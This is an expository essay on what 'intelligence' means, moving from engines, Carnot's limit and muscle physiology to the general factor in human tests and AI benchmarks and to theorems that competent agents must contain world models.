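Yudkowsky and Soares explain what they mean by "intelligence" by comparing it to an engine. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone asking a physicist what an engine is. The physicist might point at several engines and then at a rock, which isn't one. Pressed for a definition, the physicist might say that an engine is anything that converts non-mechanical energy into motion. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all do this, but they have very little in common inside. (Yudkowsky and Soares also list a hamster wheel, although a wheel only passes on motion that the muscles have already produced.)

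The comparison shows that a word can be precise and useful even if it refers only to what things do. But some useful words, such as "kidney", don't work this way. A dialysis machine does much of a kidney's work, but nobody calls it a kidney. So the comparison illustrates the capacity view but doesn't show that "intelligence" is more like "engine" than "kidney".

The comparison with engines also suggests that we learn little about a thing from knowing only that it is an engine. Someone who knows that a sealed box contains an engine knows that it needs a supply of energy and can't deliver more work than the energy it takes in. She doesn't know whether it runs on petrol or electricity, or where to look if it stops. Even the little she knows follows from the conservation of energy, which applies to all physical objects, not only engines.

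### Carnot's limit

Physicists can say much more about heat engines, such as steam turbines and petrol engines. These take in heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and release the rest into something colder. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the best possible efficiency, the share of the incoming heat that becomes work, depends only on the temperatures at which the engine takes in and releases heat.

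Suppose that in each cycle an engine takes in heat Qh from a source at temperature Th and releases heat Qc at a lower temperature Tc. Both temperatures are in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. Energy never disappears, so the work done is Qh − Qc. When heat enters or leaves something at a steady temperature, its thermodynamic entropy changes by the heat divided by the temperature. Total entropy never falls, so Qc/Tc must be at least as large as Qh/Th. The engine therefore has to release at least Qh × Tc/Th as waste heat, and its efficiency is at most

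1 − Tc/Th

A power station with steam at 800 K and cooling water at 300 K can turn at most 62.5 per cent of its heat into work. This limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on the design of the pistons or turbine blades, so it applies even to heat engines that nobody has invented yet.

Carnot's law doesn't apply to electric motors, which don't run on a flow of heat. A good motor turns more than 90 per cent of its electrical energy into motion. To reach 90 per cent in a room at 293 K, a heat engine would need a source at 2,930 K or above, more than a thousand degrees above the melting point of steel. So Carnot's law covers many designs, but only because heat engines are defined partly by how they work.

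As the earlier example of the blue and grey sky showed, no forecaster with the same information can expect an average loss below the entropy of the weather, whatever method she uses. At least one informative law therefore applies to everything that makes predictions.

### Why muscles are not heat engines

If a muscle at body temperature (310 K) were a heat engine in a room at 293 K, its efficiency could be at most 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5 per cent. To reach 25 per cent, it would need a temperature of about 391 K, well above the boiling point of water. Muscles are much more than 5.5 per cent efficient at body temperature, so they can't be heat engines.

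The German physiologist Adolf Fick made this argument in the nineteenth century. According to Schenck's obituary of him, *Zum Andenken an A. Fick*, he arrived at it through conversations in Zurich with the physicist Rudolf Clausius, who had formulated the second law of thermodynamics. Fick pointed out that a working muscle is only very slightly warmer than its surroundings. He calculated that a heat engine with such a small temperature difference could turn at most 1 per cent of its energy into work, whereas muscles achieved 25 per cent or more. He later measured the heat and work of isolated frog muscles as they flung weighted levers, and usually found an efficiency of 20 to 25 per cent, and 30 per cent at best.

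Modern figures for some muscles are lower but still high enough to support the argument. *An Equivocal Final Link* estimates the maximum efficiency of heart muscle at 16 per cent, mostly from measurements on rats and mice. That is about three times the limit for a heat engine working between 310 K and 293 K.

The physiologist Theodor Wilhelm Engelmann, whose book *Über den Ursprung der Muskelkraft* appeared in 1893, raised the good objection that the relevant temperature is that of the parts where the burning happens, which might be far hotter than the muscle as a whole. Fick replied that the hot parts would then have to make up only about a ten-thousandth of the muscle, or the whole muscle would warm up more than it does. These tiny parts would have to do all the pulling and become about 114 degrees hotter without damage.

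Engelmann's objection shows that Fick needed to know something about temperatures inside the muscle, as well as its efficiency and Carnot's law. With that fact, the measured efficiency and the general law ruled out a whole class of mechanisms, including ones that nobody had described. Shieber similarly combined a system's performance with a physical limit on storage to rule out machines that answer purely from memory.

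### What the measurements left open

Fick ruled out the idea that muscles are heat engines, but he still didn't know how they work. He correctly concluded that chemical energy must turn directly into a pulling force, but wrongly thought that the molecules that burn must also be the muscle's working parts. Physiologists now know that muscle proteins do the pulling and get their energy by splitting a separate molecule, ATP, which cells make using energy from food.

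An earlier experiment by Fick had a similar limitation. The chemist Justus von Liebig taught that muscles get their energy by burning their own protein. In August 1865 Fick and the chemist Johannes Wislicenus stopped eating anything that contained nitrogen and climbed the Faulhorn, a mountain in Switzerland. Protein contains nitrogen, so they could estimate how much protein they had burned by measuring the nitrogen in their urine. That protein could not have supplied enough energy even to lift their bodies to the summit. Critics replied that some of the nitrogen might have come out later. Schenck still thought the climb showed that muscles can run on other fuels, but it didn't show how muscles use those fuels.

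For almost a century, many physiologists also thought that an active muscle behaves like a stretched spring. *A century of exercise physiology* (Barclay, 2022) explains that, on this view, the muscle's length at the start of a contraction fixed how much energy it would release. Suppose the spring holds 10 units of energy. If the muscle pulls without moving anything, all 10 become heat. If it does 3 units of work, only 7 become heat. So a muscle that lifts a load should release the same total energy as one that can't shorten, but less of it as heat.

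In 1923 Wallace Fenn, working in the physiologist A. V. Hill's laboratory, found that muscles release more total energy, including more heat, when they do work. Fick and others had already seen extra heat, but the physiologist Magnus Blix had attributed it to differences in the muscles' length. Physiologists kept using the spring theory until 1938, when Hill used faster instruments to show that heat production rises just as a muscle begins to shorten. Researchers first showed directly in 1999 that muscles split ATP faster when they do work.

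Measurements from outside refuted the spring theory decades before anyone could observe the chemistry that replaced it, but the chemistry also explains muscle's efficiency. In the heart, according to *An Equivocal Final Link*, about 80 per cent of the energy available from food reaches ATP, and the pulling proteins turn about 20 per cent of that into work. The overall efficiency is therefore about 16 per cent. Someone who knew only that total couldn't tell which stage wastes more energy, and so wouldn't know what to change to build a better artificial muscle.

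### Corkscrews and money

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that categories like "engine" are less useful to science than they look. He was questioning multiple realisation, in which different kinds of mechanism perform the same function. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are a good example, because the first uses one lever against the rim of the bottle and the second uses two arms and a set of gears. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour don't count, because colour makes no difference to pulling a cork. Nor do a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, if both work simply by being rigid.

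If two corkscrews work by the same mechanism, they aren't a case of multiple realisation. If their mechanisms differ, few laws will cover both, apart from trivial ones such as that corkscrews remove corks. On this argument, a category based on function either has a common mechanism or is of little scientific interest.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this, since they write that there isn't much to say about the insides of all engines at once. This doesn't undermine their use of "intelligence" as a label, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a science of intelligence in general, because a science needs laws.

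Jerry Fodor defended functional categories in a 1974 paper on the special sciences, such as economics and psychology. One of his examples was Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people keep that one and spend the other. People have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, so Fodor thought it absurd to expect a physical description that covered every payment and nothing else. Yet economists can make true and informative generalisations about payments.

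Jaegwon Kim, another philosopher, objected in 1992 that a category with many mechanisms might be like jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on jadeite give no reason to expect the same results from nephrite. Fodor replied in 1997 that we have to find out case by case whether a category supports general laws. He admitted that he couldn't explain why such different mechanisms so often produce the same regularities.

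Carnot's law shows why the dispute is hard to settle with examples. Fodor's supporters can point out that the law covers turbines and piston engines, which work very differently. Shapiro's supporters can answer that it covers both because they share a relevant feature, a flow of heat from hot to cold. Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail one includes, much as two programs can differ at one of Marr's levels and match at another. For intelligence, the important question is whether informative generalisations exist at some level. One is that good predictors with the same information will come to agree. Another may be that systems that do well on some intellectual tasks tend to do well on others.

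### Horsepower and overall ratings

The psychologist Steven Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog in 2022. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker defends the general factor, the single statistical variable that summarises the tendency of people's scores on different mental tests to rise together. But he thinks it explains very little. He says it is not a mechanism, just as horsepower is a meaningful variable that doesn't explain how cars move.

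In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares the general factor of intelligence to an overall rating in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. A car with a more powerful engine often also has better suspension and a better sound system, but that correlation doesn't explain how an engine works. He makes the same point about an athlete's total score in the pentathlon.

Horsepower is a better measure than an overall rating, though, because physical laws connect it to what a car can do. To gain two metres of height every second, a 1,500-kilogram car needs at least 1,500 × 9.8 × 2 = 29,400 watts, or about 39 horsepower, whether it runs on petrol or a battery. A car with only 30 horsepower at its wheels can't do it because it lacks the power. An overall rating has no such connection. If the magazine gave more weight to the sound system, the ratings would change even though the cars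 hadn't. So even if the general factor isn't a mechanism, it matters whether it is more like horsepower or a rating.

Pinker, one of the best-known critics of treating intelligence as a quantity, says that he wants to define it "in terms of mechanism rather than magic". He suggests "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", which is a capacity judged by its results and is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The only part that concerns mechanism is "use information", which he explains as carrying out computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. That requirement might exclude Block's machine, which only searches recordings, but almost any other design would meet it.

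Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks we need a goal before we can judge performance. He adds that the environment matters, since a basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college ones. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. That doesn't follow, because one ability can serve many purposes, as when someone uses the same ability to read different books.

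### A faster Einstein and a general-purpose machine

Aaronson admits he has no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead, he describes a computer that he thinks almost anyone would call superintelligent. It responds to every situation as Albert Einstein would but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In principle, it could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson adds fast copies of other scientists and writers, who could all work together, and suggests that they would soon dominate intellectual life.

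Pinker replies that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein's contributions to quantum physics were less impressive, and he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A faster Einstein would give the same answers sooner. Pinker also argues that speed helps little when searching an exponentially large number of possible theories, and that scientists would still have to wait for experiments.

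The point about experiments is fair, and Aaronson had already said that his machine would find the wait for human physicists excruciating. But the objection about searching doesn't apply to his example because, as he says in the comments, he assumed a machine with Einstein's own talent for finding promising theories and only then made it faster. Einstein's blind spots show that the machine wouldn't be superhuman at everything, but the example doesn't require it to be. They still support Pinker's view that Einstein had a particular set of mechanisms and not just a large amount of one thing.

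Pinker's other comparison is with Superman. Anyone can imagine a being that flies, has X-ray vision and is almost impossible to injure, but no single physiology called "superpower" produces all these abilities. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but they used a different technology for each. Aaronson replies that people can use a computer to talk to friends, play music, read books, order food and do difficult calculations, though a sceptic in the nineteenth century might reasonably have asked why anyone would expect one device to do such different things.

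The computer is a good counterexample to the claim that very different abilities must need different machines. It gives less support to the view that mechanisms don't matter, because computers can do so many things thanks to a particular organisation, in which a processor follows instructions that people can replace. A faster processor doesn't add new abilities by itself, since someone still has to provide a program for each one. The example therefore leaves open whether intelligence could be general in a stronger sense, where one improvement would make a system better at many tasks at once.

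### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern since. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single variable typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests.

This percentage follows almost directly from how strongly the tests correlate. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the variable that captures the most variation accounts for a share of

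(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair among ten tests correlates at 0.5, a single variable can account for 55 per cent of the variance in scores. If the tests are uncorrelated, the share falls to 10 per cent, because the variable can then account for no more variance than one test contributes. A large share therefore confirms that scores rise together but doesn't explain why.

Krakauer distinguishes between the general factor as a statistical pattern and as a cause. Spearman thought the pattern came from a kind of mental energy. Others have suggested that it comes from the speed or efficiency of neurons, or from a particular brain network. On these theories, people with more of the common cause do better at everything.

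Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that no such cause is necessary. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, half of those each one uses. If a person's score depends on how well the relevant elements work, the two tests will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would give the same 55 per cent, even though the elements are independent.

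Abilities may also help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of what she reads, and reading teaches her more words and gives her more to reason about. Scores on vocabulary, comprehension and reasoning tests could therefore become correlated even if the abilities started out unrelated. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this theory, called mutualism, in 2006. In both Thomson's theory and mutualism, the general factor is a useful summary, like an overall car rating.

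Krakauer also lists evidence that the pattern is more than an accident of particular tests. The general factor predicts education, job performance and health, and general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. But a summary of many abilities could also predict these outcomes, and it would be nearly the same for each set of tests if each sampled enough abilities. The theories do make different predictions about training. If abilities support one another, improving a child's vocabulary should gradually help her reasoning, while on a pure common-cause theory it should help only her vocabulary.

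A common cause also doesn't have to be a part of the system. Expensive cars tend to have better engines, suspension and sound systems because their makers spent more on each. That spending explains why the ratings of these parts rise together, but it isn't a part of the car. Pinker gives a somewhat similar account of people when he describes the general factor as combining many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of signals between neurons.

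The general factor also describes differences between people, not how any one person thinks. If every car were identical, no general factor would appear in their ratings, but they would all still drive. Similarly, if everyone had the same abilities, the general factor would vanish without anyone becoming less intelligent. A theory of the general factor can therefore be right and still leave out most of what Sloman, LeCun and Byrnes wanted to explain.

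### The general factor in AI benchmarks

AI researchers have recently found the same pattern in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation.

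*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each being one model at one level of reasoning effort. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. From that average, the formula above gives 81 per cent as the largest component's share of the variance, and the measured share was 79 per cent. Both figures are well above the usual human range.

Part of the explanation is that newer models are better at almost everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Reading scores and running speeds would similarly rise together in a group of children aged four to sixteen, because both improve with age. Krakauer and Zhu therefore each adjusted the scores for release date. In Krakauer's set of 19 models and 5 benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77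 per cent. In Zhu's analysis, its share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, although the sample was too small to rule out no fall.

So the factor seems to reflect more than date. Zhu also points out that adjusting for date removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 openly available models on 6 benchmarks and found a strong general factor that rose consistently with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Abilities specific to single benchmarks behaved differently. Once they had accounted for the general factor, skill at following instructions depended mainly on how developers had trained the model after its initial training, and size made little difference. Some of the methods associated with better instruction-following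 were also associated with worse performance on a test of reasoning about stories.

Zhu tested whether one number is enough to predict a model's scores on benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work. The model's average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in these scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. The three factors predicted better only with linear methods, which fitted best. With another family of methods, the average predicted better. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models, though three factors may capture slightly more.

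Krakauer subtracted the general factor and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks became negative, which he takes as evidence of specialised abilities underneath. The subtraction itself mostly explains this result. When all the benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, as they do here, subtracting it makes each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one benchmark has to come with low scores on others. With 5 benchmarks, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two hardest tests, one in mathematics and one in science, stayed positively correlated, which is more interesting, but this result comes from only 19 models.

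Studies also differ in the number of factors they find. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, while David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in 2024. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this mainly to changes in the models that researchers test and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. The choice of models has an especially large effect. Most of these studies compare language models built in similar ways, and the correlations would have been much weaker if the studies had included chess programs, pocket calculators and navigation apps.

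Judging intelligence by results becomes easier when scores rise together. Legg and Hutter's measure can rank agents very differently depending on the weights it gives to different environments. But if a model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on the rest, most reasonable weights will give similar rankings. This helps more with broad comparisons than with choosing the best model. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of by leaderboard score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent.

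### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all, much as carmakers do with the features of expensive cars. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

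Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found one much weaker pattern in the scores, which was only on the edge of statistical significance. Some models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five clearest examples were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar tasks and the benefits didn't spread to mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would need less if every improvement carried over to everything else.

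The blogger Scott Alexander argues for something closer to the deep world in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He thinks the word "intelligence" is useful in the same way as "strength". The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, wrestling and almost any other test, though it may be unclear whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. In people, verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, almost as high as the 0.76 for left and right grip strength.

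Alexander recalls that many AI researchers used to dismiss talk of general intelligence. To them, it was like thinking that a car is made of horsepower, and that engineers could just add more of it without worrying about pistons and spark plugs. But OpenAI made its networks larger, gave them more data and got improvements on a very wide range of tasks without hand-coding a solution to each. Alexander adds that the network also needs a suitable arrangement, so he doesn't think the architecture is irrelevant.

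This history is good evidence that size and data are common causes of better scores. It is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability, because the training data also covered a wide range of subjects. A larger network trained only on games of Go would probably play better Go, but nobody would expect it to write better essays. Size may help a model learn each of the many things in its data, even if those things have little to do with one another.

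AI researchers can investigate this more directly than psychologists, because they can make exact copies of a model. They could train one copy further on mathematics alone, leave the other as it was, and compare the two on legal questions, coding and chess. If the training helped with all of these, that would support the deep explanation or something like mutualism. If it helped only with mathematics, that would suggest that the general factor in finished models results more from developers working on everything at once.

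## Whether competence requires a particular inner structure

Fick used a muscle's efficiency to rule out one kind of mechanism, but he couldn't tell from it which mechanism muscles use. Several researchers have tried to infer more from performance by proving that any system that performs well enough must contain a model of its surroundings. If such a proof succeeds, good results across many tasks are evidence about what is inside a system, and the capacity and architecture views partly converge.

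### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known attempt to show that competence requires a particular inner structure. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as the mechanism that keeps a cow's blood at the same temperature in a cold wind. Conant and Ashby concluded that regulation requires making a model, and that a brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

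They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome never varies. Suppose half of all days are hot and half are cold, and a controller keeps a greenhouse mild by opening the vent on hot days and shutting it on cold ones. If it leaves the vent shut on one hot day in ten, the greenhouse is mild on 95 per cent of days and stifling on 5 per cent, so the entropy is 0.29 bits. If it never makes this mistake, the entropy is zero.

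The proof considers a regulator that sometimes responds differently to the same state of the system, with different results. It could lower the entropy of the results by always choosing the response whose result is more common overall, so the best possible regulator always gets the same result from a given state. If two responses to a state have the same result, the regulator can drop one without raising the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a rule that gives one response for each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model.

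"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves far less than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby admit that some regulators that are not models work equally well, though they are unnecessarily complicated. Their definition of a model also includes rules that give the same response to every state of the system. Under that definition, a thick stone wall would count as a model of the weather if it kept a cellar cool all year.

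John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly. The greenhouse controller never has to work out from the clouds whether the day will be hot, though most people would expect a model to be for exactly that. Even Wentworth's repaired version shows only that the best regulators behave as if they first worked out the state and then responded to it.

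Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a heater overheats the plants to the same temperature every day, the outcome has zero entropy. A comment under Wentworth's post imagines a regulator that does nothing while the streets reliably fill with garbage. Another reader replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular, which fits the definition but makes it not much help for understanding intelligence.

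*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Other writers still accept the slogan as stated. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts that a regulator must contain a model, citing the thermostat, but denies that containing a model makes anything conscious.

### Two repairs

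Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator would have to keep a model. Suppose a woman watches someone draw balls from a bag, and will later have to accept or refuse a bet that the next ball is red. If she already knows what odds the bet will offer, she can decide after watching the draws and remember only her decision. If the bet could come at any odds, she has to remember how likely red is. She can forget the order of the draws, because it would never change her decision.

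In the general version, the regulator must store something before it learns which decision it faces, and then decide as well as possible. It stores as little as it can, and the possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in what it has learned would matter to at least one of them. Wentworth proves that what it stores must then match the probabilities of the system's states, given what it has observed. This result is closer to a claim about architecture, but partly because the set-up already includes a memory. It also doesn't specify what form the memory takes. The woman, for example, could write down "70 per cent" or put seven matches in one pocket and three in the other.

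Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that does cover every good regulator, by changing what "model" means. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each of the agent's inner states, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it and call that list the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, like those of a person who reasons from the same inputs and occasionally forgets something.

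A doorstop counts as a good regulator in Virgo and colleagues' sense, because an observer can credit it with one permanent belief about the door. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, also counts. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model an observer attributes to a system may be trivial, and they hold that it belongs to the observer as much as to the system. We therefore learn very little about what is inside a system from knowing that it is a good regulator in this sense.

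### Richens and colleagues' setting

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a more demanding result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They ask whether a competent agent must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and they don't accept a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need to learn this, because it can keep looking at the world instead of representing it.

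The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always observes its current state, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. A world model here is a table of all those probabilities, accurate to within some error.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, it should look for the engineer.

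Richens and colleagues assume a limit on the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. They also assume that the agent always responds the same way to the same history and goal, but they assume nothing about its design or training. Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, their result does not require consistent preferences.

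### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot's attempts to grip a cup succeed 70 per cent of the time. An observer can discover this rate without looking inside the robot or watching any attempts. She gives it the goal of trying the grip ten times and succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must begin with one action to aim for "at most k" and a different action to aim for "more than k". After that it can't influence the number of successes, so the best it can do is choose the more likely outcome.

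| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 7. An agent that may fall 20 per cent short of the best possible success rate must also switch at 7, because switching at 6 or 8 would leave it more than 20 per cent short. One that may fall 50 per cent short could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

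The switching point gives only a rough estimate of the probability. A perfect agent would also switch at 7 if the grip worked 65 or 74 per cent of the time. In Richens and colleagues' algorithm, the observer subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing by the number of tries, which gives 6.5/10, or 65 per cent. In their proof of the general error bound, they divide without subtracting, which gives 70 per cent. With 100 tries instead of 10, a perfect agent would switch at 70, and the two estimates would be 69.5 and 70 per cent.

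By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can fill in the whole table. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result, and the first action adds another, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. At that depth, the error with a perfect agent is at most about 14 percentage points. With 100 tries, the limit is under 5 points, and it rises to only 6.5 points for an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate. Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster for nearly perfect agents and long goals, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

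The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a 1 per cent chance, 100 tries allow an error of about 1 percentage point, so a perfect agent might treat the outcome as impossible. Competence over long sequences therefore requires good information about common events, but an agent can do very well by this standard without knowing about a rare disaster.

### Agents that look one step ahead

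Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal that concerns only the next state, its choices do not narrow the possible values of the probability that a given action leads to a given result. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If one key opens a door 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, it picks the first, but it would do the same if the figures were 7 and 6 per cent. Longer goals require it to weigh several chances against each other, so ranking the actions is no longer enough.

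So the theorem links a world model to a particular kind of competence. A system can excel at very many one-step tasks without the information that LeCun's world model supplies.

### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and gave them goals of depth 10 to 600.

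For agents trained for 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, where it levelled off. For agents trained for only 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155. The procedure can't recover knowledge that an agent lacks, and in 500 steps an agent can try each action in each state only about five times.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. But the researchers had built each agent with an explicit world model and a planner that used it. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can find a model known to be there, without testing whether agents trained without a built-in model acquire one.

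### Agents that toss coins or can't see where they are

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. Such an agent could toss a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k". It would win half the time whatever k was, so it would always do at least half as well as the best choice, but the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half. An agent that does better than a coin must favour the better bet whenever the difference is large, so the observer can look for the value of k at which its preference changes. The estimates are less exact than for an agent that doesn't randomise: with 100 tries, a 70 per cent chance and a δ of 0.2, the error is guaranteed to be no more than about 8 points, compared with 5.

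Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most seven successes in ten" covers 968 sequences of success and failure, whereas each of his goals offers a choice between just two, such as three successes in a row or a single failure. If the grip works 70 per cent of the time, a perfect agent prefers three successes (34 per cent) to one failure (30 per cent), but prefers one failure to four successes (24 per cent). Those two choices alone show that the grip's success rate is between 68 and 72 per cent.

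His most surprising result is that the theorem still holds when the agent can't fully observe its surroundings, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals set no time limit, so after its first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It will eventually reach the right state and take the right action often enough, and it can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Only its first action requires intelligence, because that action is a bet for which it needs the probability.

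Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead let the observer restart the environment and query the agent repeatedly, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe.

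### Whether the goals assume the answer

Cifuentes's explanation also makes the original theorem seem less surprising. The goals in the proof are bets about how often each action has each result, such as a bet that a robot will drop a cup at least three times in ten. An agent that does well at all of them must therefore have the information needed to bet well. Few real tasks have goals like these. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes a similar criticism, calling the class of goals unnatural and noting that success at them is equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities.

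Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, but they leave the search for them to future work. The conclusion would be weaker for an agent with one ordinary goal. In the paper's environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the policy of an agent with a single goal and a fixed action for each state fits into about 46 bits. That is far too little to record what all 100 combinations of state and action lead to, so such an agent can hold only partial information about its world.

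*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines agents that are competent in some places and not in others, as most real systems are. Where an agent performs below the required level, its behaviour would count as competent under some false model of the environment, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour which model is true. General agents tend to be close to perfect only at critical points, such as a doorway that many routes pass through, so an observer may be able to recover only fragments of the model.

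Other kinds of competence require more information. If the temperature in a greenhouse and the reading on its thermometer always change together, an agent with many goals there can predict both without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge if someone replaces the thermometer with a faulty one. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. The range of situations in which a system succeeds is therefore evidence about how much it knows, which connects the two views.

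### From information to parts

The theorem reveals much less about how an agent organises what it knows. It establishes that an observer could calculate the table of probabilities from the agent's policy, but the observer does the calculating. Similarly, a locksmith can work out the heights of the pins in a lock from its key, although the key neither stores nor consults a description of the lock. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

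A version of Block's machine could have a list containing a good action for every goal and every possible history. It would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover an accurate world model from its choices. Yet its only parts would be the list and the routine that searches it. Anyone who agrees with Block that such a machine isn't intelligent must conclude that containing a world model, in this sense, isn't enough for intelligence.

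A limit on memory would exclude this machine, as it did for conversation. The environment that Richens and colleagues used allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ different ten-step histories, and the list would need an entry for each of them under each goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Describing the environment itself takes only 2,000 probabilities, at least three-quarters of them zero. A system that fits in a real computer and can still handle all those goals must work out its actions from something much smaller than the list, and the probabilities are an obvious candidate.

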